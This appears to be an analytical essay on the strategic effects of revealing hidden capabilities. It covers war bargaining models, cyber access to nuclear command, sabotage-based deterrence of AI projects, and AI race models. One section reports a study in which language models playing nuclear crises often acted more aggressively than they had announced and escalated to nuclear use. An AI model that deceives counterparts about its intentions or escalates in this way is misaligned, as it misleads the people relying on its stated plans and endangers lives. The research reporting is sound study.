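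Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found faster rediscovery than RAND did. They examined more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated in 2017 that 15 to 20 per cent were independently rediscovered within a year. The RAND flaws came from a group that developed exploits privately, while the others had been reported so that developers could fix them. Skilled attackers may choose flaws that other people are unlikely to find, so each rate may be right for its sample.

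These rates determine how large a reserve a state needs. Suppose it wants to have 20 working flaws in three years and loses each one as soon as somebody else finds it. At RAND's rate, it needs about 24 today. At 17.5 per cent a year, it needs about 36. If AI raised the rate to 50 per cent, it would need 160 and would lose 140 of them over the three years.

The 50 per cent figure is invented, but Anthropic's counts suggest that AI has made flaws much easier to find and that patches lag far behind discoveries. RAND's historical rates should therefore not be used to predict how long a stockpile will last now.

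It is much less clear how many secret government stockpiles AI has damaged. Public ledgers show which flaws the models found, but not how many of them an intelligence agency already held. Finding a flaw also does not remove it. If patches continue to lag behind discoveries, an agency may still use a flaw that several others know about, at least against targets that update their software slowly.

AI can also help the owner find new flaws to replace the lost ones. A state with a good model might let most of its old stockpile expire and still attack whenever it wanted. A rival would then learn less from the number of flaws a state claims to hold than from evidence of how quickly it can find more. That evidence would also stay relevant for longer, because a count of undisclosed flaws can be true when a government announces it and badly out of date by the time of a crisis.

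## Whether a believed advantage deters or provokes

A state that proves it has a hidden capability hopes its rival will back down, but the rival may instead attack while it still can. The rival's choice depends largely on whether the capability exists yet.

### War because the rival does not believe

Suppose states A and B have to divide a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and each side loses 0.08 whatever the result. A has a hidden capability that gives it a 0.7 chance of winning. B does not know about the capability and puts A's chance at 0.5.

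A expects 0.7 − 0.08 = 0.62 from a war, so it will not settle for less. B expects 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42, so it will leave A no more than 0.58. No division satisfies both, so they fight. If B believed that A's chance was 0.7, it would expect only 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22 from a war and would let A have up to 0.78. Any split that gave A between 0.62 and 0.78 would then suit both sides better than fighting.

A does not have to convince B completely, because B will offer the 0.62 that A wants once it puts A's chance of winning at 0.54. In this model, a deal is possible unless the two sides' estimates of that chance differ by more than the combined cost of the war, which is 0.16 here. If each side expected to lose 0.12 instead of 0.08, they could settle even if they still disagreed by 0.2.

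Fearon's account of Japan and Russia in 1904 describes a war of this kind, and AI may make such disagreements about relative strength more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot count AI capabilities as easily as aircraft or missiles, and that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who was ahead.

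### War because the rival does believe

Now suppose A's capability won't be ready until next year. Both sides agree that A would have a 0.5 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.7 chance next year. They will divide the territory only once, next year, after the capability arrives.

If B fights now, it expects 0.42. If it waits, A will be able to get 0.62 by fighting and will not accept less, which leaves B at most 0.38. B therefore launches a preventive attack now. A would promise B a share of 0.45 to avoid the war, since A also expects only 0.42 from fighting this year. But next year A would do better by breaking the promise, and B knows it. This is a commitment problem, which can lead to war even when neither side has made a mistake or hidden anything. It is Fearon's other main explanation for wars between rational governments, and the political scientist Robert Powell developed it in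 *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

A true disclosure can cause this war. Suppose B is unsure whether A's programme will succeed, and expects the two sides to divide equally whatever they save by not fighting. B would get 0.5 next year if the programme failed and 0.3 if it succeeded, and it prefers to attack if it puts the programme's chance of success above 0.4. If B's estimate is 0.2, it expects 0.46 and waits. If a convincing demonstration by A raises that estimate to 0.8, B expects only 0.34 and attacks.

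The result depends on the states dividing a single good once, after the shift in power. If the territory produced something worth 1 every year, A could compensate B in advance. Suppose there are two years, and a war this year would settle the division for both and cost each side 0.08 a year. B expects 2 × 0.42 = 0.84 from fighting. A can offer B 0.55 this year, and B expects 0.3 next year, so peace gives B 0.85, slightly more than war.

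Compensating B may not prevent a war if the advantage lasts a long time. If ten years follow the shift, B expects 11 × 0.42 = 4.62 from fighting now. Even if A gave B the whole territory this year, B would get only 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4 by keeping the peace. Announcing an advantage before it arrives is therefore most dangerous when the advantage is permanent.

Some writers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all intellectual tasks, could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that governments that believe this have an incentive to go to war to stop an adversary from getting AGI, especially if the adversary cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination. Mazarr has the same worry about the United States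 and China in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), and notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

Whether AI could provide such an advantage is far from certain. Fearon himself doubts it in a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that nuclear-armed states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even an extremely capable AI would struggle to overcome. A government might still attack because it wrongly believed that its deterrent was about to become useless. But the model's cost of war would be much higher than 0.08 for a preventive war against a nuclear power, making an attack less attractive. Researchers therefore disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

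### The security dilemma and Able Archer

A state can alarm its rival even if it has no aggressive plans and makes no announcement. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they take similar steps, and all may end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. Jervis later argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

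Outsiders find it especially hard to tell whether a hidden capability is meant for defence or attack. An AI model that finds software flaws can help a government patch its own systems or break into those of its rivals. An outsider who knows only that the model exists cannot tell which use the government intends.

When both sides plan for the worst, as McNamara thought the Americans and Soviets were doing, each build-up can prompt the next. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each and neither wants more than the other. Each fears that the other may have 20 per cent more missiles than it can see, and builds enough to match that number. Both then have 120 missiles, then 144 after a second round and about 173 after a third. Neither state has lied, and the doubt that led them to build was unfounded from the beginning.

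Historians still argue about whether fears of this kind nearly caused a nuclear war in November 1983. NATO staff were rehearsing procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. US-Soviet relations were already very poor. The Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the Americans were about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

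Soviet intelligence had also been running Operation RYaN since 1981, in which officers abroad were told to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, his colleagues sent them in without believing them. If he was right, Moscow's requests produced some of the warnings it received.

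During the exercise, the Soviets put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level. In a 1990 report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

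Other evidence suggests that Soviet leaders were less frightened. An American intelligence estimate in May 1984 concluded that they had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles also rejects the usual story. The aircraft alert does not prove that Soviet leaders feared an attack, because cautious commanders might raise readiness during a large enemy exercise without expecting one. Able Archer is therefore good evidence that one side can misread the other's routine activity as dangerous, or at least feel obliged to guard against it, but weak evidence that the world came close to war.

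### Secret access to nuclear command

In the bargaining example, A could prevent the first war by proving what it could do. But some capabilities cannot be proved without destroying them. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) examines the most dangerous case, a confrontation in which one side has secretly broken into the computers and communications that the other uses to control its nuclear weapons.

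Nuclear weapons deter because rivals know about them, but a way into a rival's network is useful only while it stays secret. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* concludes that states do better to use cyber operations than to threaten them, and that the opposite is true of nuclear weapons.

Suppose A could gain 20 by seizing a disputed island but would lose 100 if B retaliated with nuclear weapons. If A were certain that B would retaliate, it would stay away. But A has broken into B's command system and thinks it has a 0.9 chance of blocking the order to retaliate, so it now expects to gain 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10. B does not know about the intrusion, so it still thinks its deterrent is reliable and A's threats are a bluff. Both sides therefore have reason to stand firm. A could correct B's mistake only by revealing the intrusion, and B would then fix the vulnerability.

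A may also be wrong about its own chances. A state cannot fully test an attack on a rival's nuclear command without risking discovery, and the rival may change its software for unrelated reasons. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, emphasises how hard it is to gain remote access to such systems and control them covertly. In the example, if A's real chance of blocking the order were 0.7, it would expect to lose 10 by going ahead.

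Secrecy makes it harder for A's government to notice this error. American plans for such operations fall under the special access programmes that Green and Long criticise, so few officials can compare them with the rest of national policy. Lindsay, in *Digital Strangelove*, traces what he calls the cyber commitment problem to this level of secrecy. He accepts that a government may reasonably want such options in case deterrence fails, but thinks its leaders should consciously weigh their value against the risk that they will cause the failure.

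*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) offers some evidence from a crisis wargame. Researchers varied whether teams had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command and whether their own command was vulnerable. They found that the greater danger was overconfidence in the cyber weapon, which encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. They saw a secondary danger in vulnerable teams, which were more inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

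This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's concern about the side that holds the secret. It is weaker evidence about what real leaders would do, since the players knew nobody would die. Some players were also told that their command was vulnerable, whereas in Gartzke and Lindsay's most worrying case the victim does not know this.

A victim that finds an intruder cannot be sure whether he was preparing an attack or only wanted to read messages. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* quotes Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's warning that cyber threats to nuclear systems increase the risk that somebody will use a weapon because of a false alarm or miscalculation.

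### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

If a state fears the AI that a rival is building, it might be able to stop the project without going to war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence system based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI.

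The proposal assumes that states will watch each other's progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state seems close to using it to dominate its rivals, they threaten to sabotage the project. They could begin with covert operations that spoil a model's training, then physically attack data centres. A state that expects this response has little to gain by trying to dominate.

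Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it is better to make the threat predictable. The original proposal includes agreed escalation steps, greater openness about data centres, and building them away from cities.

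In the bargaining example, B expects 0.3 if A's capability arrives, 0.5 if it does not, and 0.42 from a war now. Suppose B can try to sabotage the project, which lowers B's payoff by 0.02, and A does not retaliate. If the sabotage always works, B gets 0.48 and has no reason to start a war. If it works half the time, B expects only 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.38, so war is more attractive. Sabotage is better than war only if it works more than 70 per cent of the time.

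In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The comparison is imperfect because mutual assured destruction has a state retaliate after a nuclear attack, which it would almost certainly notice, while MAIM requires it to recognise a dangerous AI project before the danger appears and then attack first.

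AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it much harder to observe a rival's progress than the proposal suggests. Satellite photographs of a large data centre cannot show whether the programmers inside have found a much better way to train a model. Spies might find out, but their reports could be late or wrong, and the target would have good reason to mislead them.

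Suppose 10 of every 100 foreign projects are close to a dangerous breakthrough. An intelligence agency that flags 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the 90 harmless ones would identify 8 dangerous projects, miss 2 and raise 9 false alarms. If its government attacked after every alarm, more than half of its attacks would hit projects that posed no immediate threat. If the government waited for better evidence, it would miss more of the dangerous ones.

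MAIM also gives states a reason to make observation harder, because rivals can sabotage a project they can see. A determined government would hide its best work or spread it over many sites. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret nuclear weapons programme, which Braut-Hegghammer argues was partly a result of the attack. Openness about data centres could limit this problem, but the state most likely to be sabotaged has the least reason to agree to it.

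A false claim could also be dangerous under MAIM. A company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors may convince a foreign government that it has to act. The company's independence from its own government might not reassure the foreign one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's achievement with AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, as an extension of American state power.

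According to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Governments that doubt this claim have little reason to risk a war over a data centre, but if they believe it, a state in the lead may decide that the prize justifies the risk of being sabotaged. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible when governments fear superintelligence most, which is also when they have most reason to pursue it secretly.

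### Promising not to abuse an advantage

The state in the lead could try to reassure its rivals instead. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this because they think no state can trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it. Patell and Guest ask what would make such trust possible. They focus on US restraint, by which they mean deciding not to threaten other countries' survival even with a decisive strategic advantage.

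In one model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only its own government knows which. The leading state sends a signal, which its rival sees before deciding whether to make a preventive attack. If the rival waits, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to abuse it.

Suppose that each side loses 20 in a preventive war. An aggressive leader gains 50 by abusing its advantage, while a restrained leader gains nothing. The rival loses 100 if the leader abuses the advantage. Patell and Guest consider four ways to attach a cost to the signal, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek. This table shows what an aggressive leader chooses once it has the advantage, if the signal's cost is 60.

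| Signal | When the leader pays | Payoff if it abuses the advantage | Payoff if it refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Only if it breaks the promise | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | 50 − 60 = −10 | −60 |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | 50 − 60 = −10 | −60 |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, with a refund if it refrains | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 |

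A sunk cost does not restrain an aggressive leader, which still does better by abusing the advantage after spending 60. Nor does a sunk cost show the rival which kind of leader it faces. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid a preventive war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50 later. An aggressive leader can therefore copy any signal that a restrained one would be willing to send. The same is true of instalment costs.

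A binding promise or a deposit can prevent an attack by the rival, even though it does not reveal whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. Both kinds of leader make the promise, and the rival does not attack because even an aggressive leader would not gain by breaking it. This requires the penalty to be at least as large as the gain from abuse. If the gain were 50 and the penalty only 30, an aggressive leader would still come out 20 ahead by breaking its word.

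Patell and Guest also find an odd case in which the two kinds of leader behave differently. It requires an aggressive leader that would rather fight a preventive war than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because waiting might let its rival catch up. If the penalty in this example is also at least 70, the aggressive leader refuses to make the promise and the rival attacks it. The rival correctly learns that the leader is aggressive, but the signal does not prevent the war.

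The main practical problem is finding a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. The gain from dominating the world might be 500 rather than 50, and a state that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation. Its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. A deposit would not depend on voters or reputation. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But powerful AI might make the United States so rich that it would not mind losing the chips, or strong enough to take them back.

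Leaders can also change. Patell and Guest calculate that a rival will attack if the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive is higher than the loss from war divided by the loss from abuse, here 20/100 = 0.2. They apply this to the binding promise, but the result holds only if the new leader would break that promise. A penalty of 60 would still stop an aggressive successor who valued domination at 50, but not one who valued it at more than 60.

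A rival that is unsure about everything may not need such strong guarantees. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.5 chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 0.5 chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 0.5 chance that the Americans would then abuse it. The chance of all three is 0.125, so the rival waits because it expects to lose 12.5 by waiting and 20 by attacking.

Now suppose an impressive demonstration raises the first two chances to 0.8 each. The combined chance rises to 0.32, and the rival attacks. To prevent the attack, the United States would have to persuade the rival that the chance of abuse was below about 0.31. A state that advertises its capability therefore needs to offer more reassurance about its intentions than one that keeps quiet.

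Patell and Guest suggest several measures that could together provide some reassurance. The United States could strengthen Congress's control over the use of force, restrict secrecy around AI-derived weapons, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Each has drawbacks. Developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably, and foreign governments would have to confirm that there was no secret model without them. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead other countries to expect such weapons, increasing the fear the rules were meant to reduce.

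### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) to play out nuclear crises between two rival states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had larger conventional forces and 347 warheads.

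In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose the one it would actually take, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate choice. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

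| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in roughly three quarters of turns, and Gemini did so in half. Claude's announcements became less reliable as the crisis grew more serious. At low levels of escalation, 84 per cent of its actions matched its announcements, but at middle levels, 70 per cent were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it.

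Threats rarely made an opponent back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, the other side de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level that the accident rule raised.

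The games also illustrate the difference between capability and resolve. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time it played another model, even though Payne credits it with nuclear superiority in those games. Its opponents had learned that it usually held back. When there was a deadline, it escalated much further and won most of its games, sometimes against opponents whose written reasoning still assumed it would hold back as it had before.

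These results are weak evidence about human leaders, partly because the rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that conceded would usually have moved closer to defeat. A real leader might save his country by conceding, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew the missiles from Cuba.

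The instructions may also explain some of the behaviour. They described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini's written reasoning in that role often described unpredictability as useful. Payne argues that the models' styles persisted when they changed sides, which suggests that the role was not the only cause. But 21 games across seven scenarios are too few to separate the effects of the model, the role and the deadline.

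Payne concludes that leaders who believe each other's threats may escalate faster. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the ratings were equally high, but the game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game for each outcome, the simulation cannot show whether credibility makes conflict more or less likely.

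In an earlier study that Payne cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive and more sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Payne's games hid each side's next move and whether an escalation was accidental, but gave neither side a secret weapon, so they test deception about intentions much more directly than deception about capabilities.

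## Whether telling competitors slows or speeds an AI race

A government that fears a rival's AI project may threaten to attack or sabotage it. A company usually has no such option, and is more likely to respond to an impressive competitor by working faster. If the company saves time by cutting back on safety, the competitor that revealed its capability may have put everyone in more danger, including itself. But companies also race because they do not know what their competitors have, and better information might calm some of them. Formal models of the choice to reveal a capability give conflicting results about the effect of openness.

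### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), an early and much-cited paper, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

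The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. With full enmity (e = 1), a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, all teams know everyone's. They thought the first condition was close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

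When teams know everyone's capabilities, the strongest team wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, two teams might have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3, with full enmity (e = 1). If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, the weaker team would cut its own to just under 0.2 and win, because a small chance of success is better than none. The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 0.7. The weaker team could then win only by abandoning safety completely, and it would gain nothing by doing so because disaster would be certain.

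If each team knew only its own capability, two teams with full enmity would each choose a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team would choose 0.8, leaving only a 0.2 chance of disaster. In this case, learning how close the other team is makes the race much more dangerous.

The effect is the opposite if the weaker team's capability is only 0.4, which makes the lead 1.2. A stronger team that knows this can choose full safety and still win, while one that knows only its own capability still chooses a safety level of 0.8. Public knowledge therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. The overall effect depends on how often each kind of race occurs and how much risk it carries.

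This table gives the average chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Each team's capability is drawn at random from a range with maximum μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, interprets μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is low, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer safety precautions.

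| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Public knowledge is the most dangerous in the first two rows, but safer than private knowledge in the third. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. Both situations become less common as μ rises, but the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

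Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it to themselves when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They added that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement. Their main warning about openness therefore depends on teams being unable to make agreements with each other.

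### When the better team can lose

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states rather than companies, and lets luck affect which one wins. A number m, called decisiveness, measures how much a lead matters. If one state's score is 0.3 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 57 per cent when m is 1, 82 per cent when m is 5, and 99.8 per cent when m is 20.

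They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. As in the earlier model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back drastically on safety. The first effect is larger when luck matters enough.

Under their payoffs, luck makes a close race safer, because a state gains little by cutting corners when luck largely decides the winner. If two states with full enmity know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, or full safety if m is 2 or less. The chance of disaster is zero when m is 2, 60 per cent when m is 5 and 90 per cent when m is 20. If m is 5 and one state is a full point more capable, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to about 17 per cent.

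It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into progress, and low decisiveness when developers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. Companies that improve their models mainly by using more computing power seem closer to the first case, where openness is more dangerous, while companies that need a new idea are closer to the second.

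The Manhattan Project was part of a race in which better information might have helped. American scientists worked quickly on the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany was ahead. Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. Newsweek reported in 1947 that Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. But the Americans would have had little reason to believe a German announcement that its programme was doing badly, because Germany would have had good reason to say the same if the programme was doing well.

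Revealing a large lead can make a hostile competitor take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the side that is behind is not very capable, that side uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A developer that reveals a large lead to a bitter competitor, hoping to stop it from cutting corners on safety, may therefore make it more likely to do so.

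### Competitors that can respond

The models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu have each side choose its safety level once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and examines what makes such coordination difficult.

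In September Amodei called for pacing, which means limiting the speed of AI capability development so that safety work can keep up. Later that month, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modelled whether two profit-seeking companies would pace themselves without government intervention.

Each company chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate. There is no danger as long as neither company is above the threshold. If the leading company goes above it, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

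Two patterns of behaviour matter most in the model. In racing, both companies always develop at full speed. In pacing, two equally advanced companies that have reached the threshold advance only as fast as it rises. If one is behind, it develops at full speed to catch up, and the leader eventually slows down or pauses to let it.

For example, suppose a company working at full speed gains one unit of capability a year, and the safety threshold rises by 0.4 units a year. Each extra unit of capability raises a company's own profits by 65 per cent and cuts its competitor's by 26 per cent. The companies discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. The risk of disaster is constant above the threshold.

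With these invented numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three possibilities:

| Annual hazard rate above the threshold | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12 (about an 11 per cent chance of disaster in a year) | Racing only |
| From 0.12 to 0.30 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.30 (about a 26 per cent chance) | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

The lower limit is high because the companies in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if companies also considered the harm to others. In the middle range, both companies would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. A company that slows down while its competitor keeps racing gives up its position and reduces the risk only temporarily.

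### Racing in secret

In the model so far, each company can see the other's progress immediately. In an extension, a company deploys each new capability after a fixed delay, and its competitor can't see the capability until then. A company can therefore pretend to pace while it races with its internal models.

Suppose two companies are level and have agreed to develop at 0.4 units of capability a year, the speed at which safety advances. One secretly races at the full speed of 1 unit a year, and its competitor finds out after half a year. By then the first company has gained 0.5 units and the competitor 0.2, so the first is 0.3 ahead. This matches Fudenberg and Koh's formula, in which the lead is the lag before the competitor finds out multiplied by 1 minus the speed of safety progress, or 0.5 × 0.6. The competitor can then race too, but no faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap.

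This table continues the example with a hazard rate of 0.15. The values are multiples of a company's annual profit at the time its choice first affects its earnings.

| Choice | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both companies pace | 4.55 |
| It races, and the competitor responds immediately | 4.00 |
| It races, and the competitor responds after half a year | 4.35 |
| It races, and the competitor responds after a year | 4.70 |

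The threat of a race can deter cheating if the lag is half a year, but not if it is a year. Pacing is possible with a lag of up to about nine months. This limit falls to about three months if the hazard rate is 0.13 and rises to more than two years if it is 0.20. Below 0.12, pacing is impossible even with immediate disclosure, and at 0.30 or above it is possible with any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Such openness makes pacing possible in more circumstances but does not guarantee it. In the version of their model with a lag, both companies racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

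Armstrong and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion about openness because each team in their model learns how capable the others are, but makes only one decision and cannot retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company learns whether its competitor is keeping to a slower pace, and can speed up if it isn't. A company that publishes one impressive result mainly shows competitors how their capabilities compare with its own. If it regularly reports its internal progress, it also shows them whether it is speeding up.

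Faster information can still do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops can never start again, and that each company fears its competitor may never stop. If that fear is strong enough, both race until there is a disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop early or race forever, and faster detection can initially make early stopping harder to sustain.

In an invented example, a company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its competitor will never stop. If it stops first and the competitor never does, it loses 20, so its expected loss from stopping first is 5. It could instead wait until it sees that the competitor has stopped, but each year of waiting carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100. If news of a stop takes a year to arrive, the expected loss from waiting is about 10, so the company stops first. If the news takes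 three months, the expected loss is only about 2.5, so it waits. But if both companies wait for each other, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that early stopping becomes possible again once detection is fast enough.

### A laboratory race

These models assume that people calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of the 338 who passed a comprehension test, finished in time and met the other requirements.

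Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a £2 prize, far more than the payments for individual rounds. Players who tied shared the prize.

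A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. In the 90 per cent treatment, a winner who had made unsafe choices half the time faced a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Share of unsafe choices after the first round |
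|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers predicted before collecting data that participants would choose safe development more often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. They added the 10 per cent treatment later, and participants chose safe development somewhat less often there than in the other two treatments. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

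The other player's previous choice was a better predictor. Suppose a participant had chosen safe development in the previous round and was otherwise equally likely to choose either option next. If the other player had chosen unsafe development, the participant had about a 65 per cent chance of switching to it, according to the fullest statistical model.

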